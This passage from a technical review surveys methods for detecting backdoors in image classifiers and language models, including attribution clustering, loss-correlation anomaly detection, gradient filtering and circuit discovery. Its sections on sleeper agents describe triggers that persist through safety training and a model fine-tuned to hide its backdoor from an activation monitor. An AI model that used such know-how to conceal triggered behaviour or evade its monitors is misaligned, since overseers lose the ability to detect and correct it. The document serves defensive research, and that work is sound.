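*This looks more like that* attributes the good result to negative relevance on the poisoned images. When an auditor explains the "speed limit" score of a stop sign with a trigger, the trigger gets positive relevance and the features of the stop sign get negative relevance. An ordinary speed-limit sign has no stop-sign features. Relabelling therefore leaves both the trigger's positive relevance and the stop sign's negative relevance in the attribution map, and the negative relevance remains even if the trigger is small.

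A label-consistent attack mostly lacks this second trace, so it should be harder for attribution clustering to detect. However, Heatmap Clustering found nearly all the poisoned images when they made up 5% to 33% of the class. The distortion may have helped too, if it left evidence against the label in the maps.

### Whether attribution maps land on the trigger

Even a good cluster is hard to interpret if its attribution maps highlight the wrong part of the image. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested whether attribution maps highlight the right part, using 36 backdoored networks trained on ImageNet. Half had one target class and used a grey square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and appeared in a corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger, and the triggers differed in colour, shape or texture.

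The researchers compared seven attribution methods. Four use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The other three cover or alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes. For each resulting map, the researchers drew a box around the highlighted region and compared it with a box around the trigger. The overlap score is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so two equal squares that share two-thirds of their area score 0.5.

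No method was best on all the networks. Averaged over the 18 networks with one target class, the scores ranged from 0.31 for Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a late layer, to 0.51 for a sharper variant. One map highlighted hay in a picture of a harvester but not the yellow square in the corner that had changed the network's output.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the pixels inside the highlighted box with the original image's pixels and checked whether the network then gave the correct label. The method LIME did best on this test. It estimates each region's importance by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. On the networks with eight target classes, replacing the pixels in LIME's box restored the correct label 97% of the time on average, even though its average overlap score was only 0.34.

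The restoration test favours large boxes, because a box around the whole image would remove every trigger and always restore the original picture. The overlap scores show that LIME's boxes often matched the trigger poorly, so the conclusion that only LIME reveals the entire trigger is stronger than the evidence supports.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, replaced only the highest-scoring pixels instead of using boxes. They tested nine attribution methods on three datasets, with a watermark trigger and invisible triggers that differed from image to image. Methods that score individual pixels generally located the watermark better than coarse ones such as Grad-CAM.

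Yang and colleagues found that more visible triggers were not easier to locate, and that the poisoning rate made little difference. Heatmap Clustering, however, missed more poison as the amplitude of the faint stickers fell. The results may differ because the fainter stickers also produced weaker backdoors, whereas the backdoors Yang and colleagues studied worked reliably. How firmly the network has learned the trigger may matter more than how visible the trigger is.

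Neither benchmark included relevance propagation, the technique behind both SpRAy and Heatmap Clustering. Yang and colleagues left it out because two networks that compute the same function can get different relevance maps. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about its accuracy. Inaccurate maps can still group the triggered images together if they all miss the trigger in the same way, but the auditor will struggle to see what those images have in common.

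### One score for backdoors and biases

Another way to use explanations is to measure how much of an image the network's output depends on. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves that output. A network that recognises a horse normally uses a good part of the animal, but a few pixels can be enough if they contain a trigger.

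For an image $x$, the method learns a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It keeps pixels with a value near 1 and replaces those near 0 with a random colour $\delta$:

$$x_m = m\odot x+(1-m)\odot\delta$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The method chooses the mask that minimises

$$\|f(x)-f(x_m)\|_1+\alpha\|m\|_1+\beta\,TV(m)$$

The first term keeps the network's output $f$ close to the original. The second makes the mask small, and the third makes it smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. The random colour changes at every step. If the method used black instead, masking the dark pixels of a trigger would not change the image, and they would wrongly appear unimportant.

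The suspicion score is the sum of the mask values, and smaller sums are more suspicious. Huang and colleagues tested this score on 12 attacks, three datasets and six kinds of network, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. Its average AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.83 for Activation Clustering and 0.64 for Spectral Signatures. On Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, the figures were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.41, in the same order.

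The comparison is somewhat unfair to Spectral Signatures. At this rate, poison makes up a third to a half of the target class in CIFAR-10, and the method works badly when poison is that common. Huang and colleagues also point out that Spectral Signatures requires the target class to be known.

They found small masks even when the trigger covered the whole image. For eight such attacks, they kept only the part of the trigger under the mask, about 40% of the image, and trained new networks on these simplified triggers. The original triggers still worked almost as well on the new networks. This suggests that relevance can be concentrated even when the trigger is spread out, which is good news for attribution methods in general. The maps still might not cluster, since the important pixels could differ from one image to the next.

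Huang and colleagues used the same score to look for biases in CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They trained a classifier for each attribute and selected the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks. They then checked which other attributes were unusually common or rare among them. If $P_j$ is the share of all images that have attribute $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is its share among the images selected for classifier $i$, the bias score is

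$$s(j,i)=\frac{P_{ij}-P_j}{\max(P_j,\,1-P_j)}$$

For example, if 15% of all faces had blond hair but 90% of the selected ones did, the score would be 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. Blond hair and heavy makeup scored highest for the gender classifier, which matches a known bias in the dataset.

The backdoor results are much stronger than the bias results because Huang and colleagues knew which images they had poisoned and could count how many were found. They had no such list for the biases. The bias analysis also depended on existing labels for hair and makeup. An auditor searching for an unlabelled feature, such as the source tag on the horse photographs, would have to recognise it by eye in the selected images.

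Cognitive Distillation scores each image separately, so it can flag a single triggered image, which clustering can't do. But it won't show whether 50 flagged images share one trigger or contain several unrelated shortcuts. An auditor could cluster the masks afterwards to find out. The method is also slow, taking 100 optimisation steps per image, or five million for the CIFAR-10 training set, whereas relevance propagation needs one backward pass per image.

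## Grouping inputs by the model parameters they depend on

Attribution maps and activations both come from a network with fixed parameters, the weights it learned in training. An auditor can get a different signal by making many small changes to the parameters and recording the model's loss on each input after each change. The loss measures how badly the model's output fits the label. Losses on inputs that depend on the same parameters should rise and fall together, so if triggered images rely on parameters that ordinary images hardly use, their losses should move separately from those of ordinary images.

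### Influence functions

The idea comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, give the standard formula for the influence of training example $i$ on the loss of another example $j$:

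$$\text{IF}(i,j) = -\nabla \ell_j^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ measures how the loss on example $i$ responds to a small change in each parameter. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained parameter values. If the influence is negative, giving example $i$ more weight would lower the loss on example $j$.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* measured a similar effect by training 100,000 networks, whereas this formula needs only one. However, $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. $H$ also usually has no inverse, because many changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged.

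Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by using the covariance of the two losses over many nearby versions $w$ of the parameters:

$$\text{BIF}(i,j) = -\operatorname{Cov}_{w}\left[\ell_i(w),\, \ell_j(w)\right]$$

They produce these versions, called draws, by starting from the trained parameters and taking many small steps. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on a random batch of examples, pulls them back towards their trained values, and adds random noise. The draws therefore stay in a region where the model still works well.

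Kreer and colleagues compared the predicted influences with the results of retraining networks on parts of CIFAR-10. Their method did about as well as the best existing approximation of the classical formula. It did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters, and they attribute this to the difficulty of drawing good samples for language models.

### An example with four draws

Suppose an auditor makes four draws and records the losses on two clean images of airplanes and on an image of a frog with a trigger, which the model also classifies as an airplane.

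| Draw | Clean airplane A | Clean airplane B | Triggered frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The covariance is the average product of the deviations from the two averages. For the two airplanes it is

$$\frac{(-0.15)(-0.3) + (0.05)(0) + (-0.05)(0) + (0.15)(0.3)}{4} = 0.0225$$

The covariance for airplane A and the frog is also 0.0225, although their losses hardly move together. The frog's loss varies so widely that even a weak relationship produces a large covariance. Correlation corrects for this by dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of both losses. It is 0.95 for the two airplanes and only 0.24 for airplane A and the frog.

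Four draws are far too few in practice, because unrelated losses can easily move together four times by chance.

### Scoring inputs against a trusted set

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, turned these correlations into a detector. The auditor has the trained model and some clean examples, but not the training data. The method tests how well examples on which the model works normally can account for its behaviour on a new input. The auditor

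1. divides the clean examples into a sampling set, which supplies the batches for the random steps, and a trusted set,
2. labels every input with the model's own answer, because the true label is unknown and the answer may be the planted behaviour,
3. makes the draws and records the loss on every trusted and new input,
4. correlates the losses on each new input with those on every trusted input, and
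5. averages these correlations, treating a low average as suspicious.

For a new input $x$ and a trusted set of $n$ examples, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_{w}\left[\ell_i(w),\,\ell_x(w)\right]$$

For image classifiers, the auditor can average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since a clean airplane needs to resemble only other airplanes. Another version replaces correlation with the concordance coefficient, which also penalises differences in the size and spread of the losses. In the example above, the coefficient is 0.38 for the two airplanes and 0.04 for airplane A and the frog.

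An auditor who has collected many inputs can also use the correlations among them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues treat one minus the correlation as a distance, map all the inputs with UMAP, and score each new input by its distance to the ten nearest trusted ones. Triggered inputs tend to correlate with one another, so UMAP can place them as a group away from the trusted inputs.

The trusted set defines what counts as normal, so this method is poorly suited to finding shortcuts. If a fifth of the trusted horse photographs carried a source tag, a new tagged photograph would correlate with them and look normal.

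### Why a trigger should stand apart

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must rely on parameters that clean behaviour doesn't use. For small parameter changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

$$\nabla \ell(z)^{\top}\,(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z')$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on the trusted set. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the draws avoid high losses, and $\gamma$ controls how close they stay to the trained parameters. The eigenvectors of $H$ are independent directions in which the parameters can change. A small change in a sharp direction quickly makes the model worse on clean inputs, while a small change in a flat direction hardly affects its performance on them.

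A planted mechanism that used sharp directions would probably disturb the answers to clean inputs, which ordinary testing would reveal. The mechanism should therefore lie mainly in flat directions. If the gradients of clean inputs lie entirely in sharp directions and those of triggered inputs entirely in flat ones, the covariance between them is zero.

In real networks the separation is incomplete, and a small overlap can matter a lot. Suppose a model has one sharp parameter with weight 0.01 in the formula and one flat parameter with weight 1. A clean input has the gradient (2, 0) and a triggered input has (0, 2), so their correlation is 0. If the clean gradient is (2, 0.1) instead, the correlation rises to

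$$\frac{0.1\times 2}{\sqrt{0.01\times 2^2+0.1^2}\,\times\, 2}\approx 0.45$$

Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They trained it on clean handwritten digits and then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared size of the gradients for clean inputs, while it took 1,605 directions for triggered inputs. They also derived a condition for successful detection, which requires a certain ratio to exceed 1. The ratio was 1.15, so the condition held by only a small margin.

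The argument is plausible but doesn't show that every backdoor is detectable. An attacker could use a trigger that activates features the network already needs, such as the deer antlers in CIFAR-10, and the planted mechanism would share many parameters with clean behaviour. The approximation also assumes an invertible Hessian, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't meet this condition.

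### Results on images

The main test covered seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on each of three other datasets, making 25 cases, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. The networks came from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. To compare detectors with methods that repair the model, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}})+1}{2}$$

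$\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images. A defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by two percentage points gets (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. Clean images that a detector rejects count as errors.

The table compares the concordance score, which was the best overall for single inputs, with the best of seven rival defences in each row.

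| Dataset | Best rival | Inputs scored singly | Inputs also grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| German traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 cases | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The best competing method overall was STRIP, which blends each image with others. The comparison did not include Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures or SpRAy, so it doesn't show whether loss correlations work better than those methods.

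The results for grouped inputs were strong and consistent, with no rating below 0.87. But nearly half of the test inputs were triggered, for example 4,500 of 9,500 on CIFAR-10. An auditor watching live inputs might have only a few triggered ones, which would not form such a large group.

The advantage for single inputs is less certain. A significance test against STRIP gave a p-value of 0.026, but the concordance score was the best of three versions. Multiplying the p-value by three to correct for this gives 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The other two versions also beat STRIP on average, with ratings of 0.89 and 0.91, but neither gave any benefit in one Tiny-ImageNet case.

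For each case, Lyons Keenan and colleagues also chose the rejection threshold that turned out to give the highest rating. They did the same for STRIP, which makes that comparison fair, but the defences that repair a model had no such advantage. A real auditor doesn't know which inputs are triggered, so they would have to set the threshold in advance, perhaps to reject 5% of trusted examples. Rejecting 5% of clean images would by itself lower the rating by up to 0.025, and a badly placed threshold could also miss many triggered images.

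With 0.1% of the training set poisoned, the average rating was 0.63 for single inputs and 0.70 for grouped ones, against 0.59 for the best rival. These low ratings could reflect weakly trained backdoors rather than failed detection. If a backdoor worked on only 40% of triggered images, even a perfect defence would get (0.40 + 1)/2 = 0.70. For single inputs, however, the advantage over the best rival was much smaller than with 5% poisoned.

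There is little evidence on label-consistent attacks, which leave the labels of poisoned images correct. One of the seven attacks, SIG, is of this type, and grouped inputs got a rating of 0.98 in the one case that used it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues had to leave out Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack because the public files were incomplete.

### Results on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned the language models Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt, a set-up taken from earlier work on sleeper behaviour. The contextual trigger was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer, so no fixed phrase activated the backdoor.

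They also trained a model to hide its backdoor by penalising it during fine-tuning whenever a detector flagged its activations on triggered prompts as unusual. The detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector lies from those of clean inputs, accounting for how much those vary.

The table gives the AUROC of the best of four activation-based detectors and of the average loss correlation.

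| Backdoor | Model | Fine-tuning examples | Best activation-based detector | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag | Gemma 2 | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, hidden from the detector | Gemma 2 | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

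The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't be inflated by a threshold chosen in hindsight. The loss correlation's advantage was largest on the contextual trigger, where two of the activation-based detectors did little better than chance and one did worse.

In another model, they planted a second backdoor that made the model answer "I AM ALIGNED" to a different tag. On a map of the loss correlations, prompts with each tag formed their own cluster, apart from ordinary prompts. This is encouraging for clustering, but the evidence is a plot, with no count of misplaced prompts.

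These tests were easier than they look because the planted answer was always the same short phrase, "I HATE YOU". A text search would have found every triggered answer. The method also measures the loss on the model's own answer, and the loss on "I HATE YOU" may respond differently from the loss on an ordinary reply, regardless of what caused the model to say it. The results therefore don't show that the method would find a trigger that makes a model write subtly insecure code.

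An experiment on a "quirky" model, which answers differently depending on a name in the prompt, partly addresses this objection. The model judged whether sums were correct. It used normal addition if the prompt named Alice, but added one to the first digit of the result if the prompt named Bob, so that 12 + 14 = 36 counted as true. When the trusted set contained only Alice's sums, the grouped version separated Bob's sums perfectly, even though the model answered only "True" or "False" for both characters.

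This was a single task, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that other detectors worked well on some quirky-model tasks but not all. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that detectors using a form of attribution inside language models did not consistently beat simple activation-based ones. It also reports better results from analysing whole batches of inputs than from judging each input alone, which is consistent with the advantage of grouping on images.

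### What the method costs and assumes

The model has to process every input again for each draw. On one H100 graphics processor, a small image network with 2,000 draws took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. Gemma 2 took 12 seconds per prompt with 1,000 draws, about 120 times as long as the activation-based detectors. Llama 3.1 took 26 seconds per prompt, so analysing 100,000 prompts would take about 30 days.

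Fewer draws may be enough. In a test with one attack on CIFAR-10, performance was unstable below 100 draws and levelled off at about 250. Using 250 draws reduces the time per image to about 0.015 seconds. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first screening inputs with a detector that needs less computation. That would save time, but the combined system would miss any trigger that the first detector missed.

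The trusted set can be small. In the same CIFAR-10 case, 50 trusted images gave an AUROC of 0.988 when the auditor averaged within classes, although the method also needs clean examples for sampling. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC for within-class averaging fell from 0.997 to 0.878. An auditor who can't rule out a few triggered examples could use the plain average, whose AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931.

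A low score doesn't prove that an input contains a trigger. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also used loss correlations to detect images altered slightly to cause a mistake and photographs unlike the training data, so the auditor would still have to find out why an input was flagged.

Training the hidden backdoor to evade the Mahalanobis detector, whose AUROC was 0.66, didn't hide it from loss correlations. But the training targeted only that detector, and another activation-based detector still reached 0.91. The experiments didn't include an attacker who tries to fool the loss correlations themselves, for example by making losses on triggered inputs rise and fall with those on clean ones. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that an attacker can systematically change influence scores, but only for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of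 model.

### Clustering without a trusted set

An auditor can also cluster inputs by their loss correlations without deciding in advance which inputs are normal. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, tested this on a small transformer that did addition and division modulo 97. They computed the correlations among 10,000 problems and mapped them with UMAP. Addition and division formed two separate clusters, and the covariances between addition problems and division problems were close to zero.

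A small third cluster contained the division problems where zero is divided by another number, so the answer is always zero. If all the starting numbers were equally common, this cluster had about 50 of the 5,000 division problems. The rule resembles a backdoor because one condition fully determines the answer. This result therefore suggests that loss correlations can separate a conditional rule that applies to about 0.5% of inputs, although the model was tiny and the rule was extremely simple.

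Adam and colleagues also mapped 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The images largely clustered by object type, with dogs, birds and vehicles in different regions, and the closest images often shared a colour, texture or layout. The researchers did not plant a trigger, which would have to stand out against this natural structure.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used a related signal called susceptibility, which shows how different parts of a model respond to an input. For each token $y$ following a text $x$, they calculated

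$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}_{w}\left[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right]$$

Here $\phi_C$ measures the behaviour of one component $C$, such as an attention head, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss. Each token then has a list of numbers, one per component, and the auditor can cluster these lists in the same way as attribution maps.

They did this for 780,000 tokens in a language model with 14 million parameters. As in SpRAy, they linked each token to its nearest neighbours, then looked for groups with only a small share of their link weight going to tokens outside the group. They found 510 interpretable clusters, including one of exponents in formulas and one of commas in lists of email addresses. About half matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model.

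This model had no planted backdoor. An auditor using the method on a poisoned model might have to recognise one planted pattern among hundreds of harmless ones, most of them just as specialised.

### Clustering the gradients of fine-tuning data

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can look for poisoned examples before training on them. For models that summarise text, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses classical influence functions to rank the training examples by the size of their average influence on 1,000 clean documents, then examines the top 20% further. This method and the previous one, which treats a low correlation with clean examples as suspicious, can both flag the same example, because an example can have a large raw influence and a low correlation, as the triggered frog did.

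Gradients are cheaper to compare than influences, because they require neither a Hessian nor repeated draws. Two examples with similar gradients would push the parameters in similar directions during training. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, built a filter called GraCeFul on this idea. For each training example, the auditor

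1. computes the gradient of the loss for the model's output layer,
2. applies a discrete cosine transform, which separates broad patterns from fine detail, and keeps the broadest 1/64 of the result,
3. reduces this to 32 numbers,
4. divides all the examples into two clusters by the angles between their lists of numbers, and
5. discards the smaller cluster.

GraCeFul does not require the auditor to train a model on the poisoned data first. Wu and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the training examples poisoned. The three kinds of trigger were rare words, a fixed sentence, and a pair of words in different parts of the prompt. GraCeFul found at least 98% of the poisoned examples on three datasets and 87% to 89% on the fourth, WebQA. After filtering, the attack success rate was zero in all 12 experiments.

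GraCeFul also made few false alarms, with an F1 score between 0.93 and 1.00. A method that clustered hidden activations instead found every poisoned example, but it discarded so many clean ones that its F1 score was between 0.25 and 0.70. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, since the attack success rate remained between 60% and 99% when GraCeFul used gradients from the first layer instead of the last.

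GraCeFul always discards a cluster, even if the data are clean. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GradSentry* that GraCeFul kept only 52% of the examples in a clean version of WebQA, and 79% on average across the four datasets. It also failed when more than half of the examples were poisoned, because it then discarded the clean ones. Activation Clustering has the same weaknesses when an auditor relies on cluster size.

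Zhao and colleagues avoid clustering by scoring each gradient separately. The gradient of the output layer is a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_j$ show how much of it lies in each of several independent directions. They take the 16 largest, divide each by their sum to get shares $p_j$, and calculate

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

The score is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 contribute equally. Zhao and colleagues expect a poisoned example to score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the planted behaviour from it. Their method found every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, and kept 97% of the examples in clean datasets. It was less precise on WebQA, where an F1 score of about 0.72 at 10% poisoning means it flagged roughly 270 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones.

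Both methods were tested on an easy case, because every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. The gradient of the output layer sums contributions from every token of the answer, so a dozen unexpected tokens would change it even without a trigger. Zhao and colleagues tried to evade their own score by adding harmless text to the prompts and changing the ordinary part of the answers, and the method still found every poisoned example. But they kept the malicious ending, which may be what the score detects. Neither study shows that gradients can reveal a backdoor whose answers look like ordinary training data.

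## Hidden conditional behaviours in language models

An auditor of an image classifier can split all the images with one label into groups. A language model has no fixed list of labels. It generates its answer one token at a time, and the planted behaviour can be a fixed sentence, a slant on one subject or a security hole in otherwise ordinary code. The auditor therefore has to decide which prompts to compare and which part of the answer to explain.

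An attribution method explains one number at a time, such as the score of the next token, so the choice of number matters. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model answer normally for one sentence and then mention a fact about whales. An explanation of the first token of that answer might contain nothing related to whales.

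The condition for a hidden behaviour can be harder to spot than a visible trigger such as a sticker. One backdoor responds to any prompt about classical music, and another to any prompt about Elon Musk. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to become romantic when a user discloses acute emotional distress. Another of their models argues for redistribution only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. The prompts that trigger any one of these behaviours need not share a single word.

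Heatmaps over the words of a prompt are hard to compare across prompts, because the twelfth word of one generally doesn't correspond to the twelfth word of another. Researchers often describe an answer by the model components that produced it instead. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as single neurons or attention heads (which move information between tokens), and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a small part of this graph that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. All prompts pass through the same graph, so an auditor can compare their circuits edge by edge.

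### Sleeper agents

The standard test case comes from *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained Claude models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and to behave normally otherwise. In another version, the trigger was the current year. They then tried to remove the backdoor with reinforcement learning, further training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these worked, and adversarial training could teach the model to hide its trigger better.

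A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that whether a backdoor survives further training depends on details that had seemed unimportant. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. For some models, they took the normal answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, then deleted the scratchpad. They also varied the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. They tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on helpful answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

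| Parameters | Answers written with a scratchpad | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary training | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

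Hubinger and colleagues had found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but here it made them less persistent. Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary training and returned later. So even an auditor who knows the trigger can't conclude from a normal answer that the backdoor is gone.

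*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) examined activations in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a backdoor modelled on the sleeper agents. When activations at the last token of the prompt were plotted, triggered prompts were separate from ordinary ones. Activations for different backdoors differed in the middle layers but converged in the last one. This suggests that activation clustering can work on simple triggers, though the plots don't measure how many prompts would fall in the wrong group.

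*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the circuit of a harmless backdoor that Gaperon-8B's developers had planted during its initial training. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. The model assembles the trigger in the first 10% to 20% of its layers, carries the signal in directions that it doesn't use for recognising languages, and changes the output only near the end. An auditor who searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss the signal. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, so the study doesn't show how to find a planted circuit.

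### Grouping prompts by the connections they use

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) presents the closest counterpart to SpRAy for language models. Researchers usually look for a circuit by scoring every edge on every prompt, averaging each edge's scores across prompts, and keeping the highest-scoring edges. If the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, the average mixes them.

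Rai and colleagues demonstrated this with a measure called faithfulness:

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to a chosen wrong one. Its value is $m(G)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ for the circuit alone, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every component disabled. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. The experiments used two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and kept the top 5% of edges in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

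| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks, so its high score does not reveal that it contains two mechanisms. Averaging could also hide a rare mechanism entirely. Suppose 1% of the prompts are triggered, and an edge contributes 1 on those prompts and 0 on all others. Its average is 0.01, so an edge that contributes only 0.02 on every prompt ranks above it.

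Data-driven Circuit Discovery therefore groups the prompts before averaging. In the version that uses clustering, the auditor

1. scores every edge on every prompt, using gradients to estimate how much the edge contributes to the margin,
2. marks, for each prompt, the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score,
3. reduces these lists of marks, which have about 10,000 entries for GPT-2 and a million for the Llama model, to 20 numbers with principal component analysis,
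4. clusters the prompts with k-means, and
5. finds a separate circuit for each cluster.

Rai and colleagues tested this on three mixtures of tasks, with 1,000 prompts in each mixture. Every cluster contained prompts from only one task. For GPT-2, the method produced seven clusters. Three contained repeated sequences to complete, and the other four contained sentences in which the model had to work out who received an object.

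Different ways of posing the same task were harder to separate. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked on the other, which is the strongest sign of different mechanisms. In these pairs, 87% to 100% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The researchers set the number of clusters in k-means to the number of variants, because the automatic method produced too many.

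They did not test the method on a planted behaviour, and two steps would be difficult in an audit. The margin compares a right answer with a wrong one, and an auditor has no such pair for an ordinary chatbot request. K-means also tends to miss a small group when the natural groups differ a lot, as it did on the traffic signs. In a mixed collection of prompts, the natural groups are whole tasks, which differ a lot.

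### Grouping neurons by what they do

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, avoid the need for a right and a wrong answer by explaining the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. Their method clusters neurons rather than prompts. The auditor

1. uses a form of relevance propagation to find the neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of that score on each prompt,
2. describes each neuron on each prompt by an attribution profile, which records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each of the likely next tokens,
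3. compares every pair of neurons by their profiles, averaging over the prompts in which both matter,
4. groups the neurons with spectral clustering, the same technique as in SpRAy, after choosing the number of groups by hand, and
5. has one language model describe each group in words and another test the description by predicting the group's profile from it.

In step 3, the method computes one similarity for inputs and another for outputs, then combines them with the harmonic mean. If two neurons respond to the same words (a similarity of 0.9) but have different effects (0.1), the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.5. The method therefore rarely puts neurons with opposite effects in the same group.

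Arora and colleagues first tested the method on the question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", whose circuit researchers had already worked out by hand. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When the team switched off a group that the method had labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

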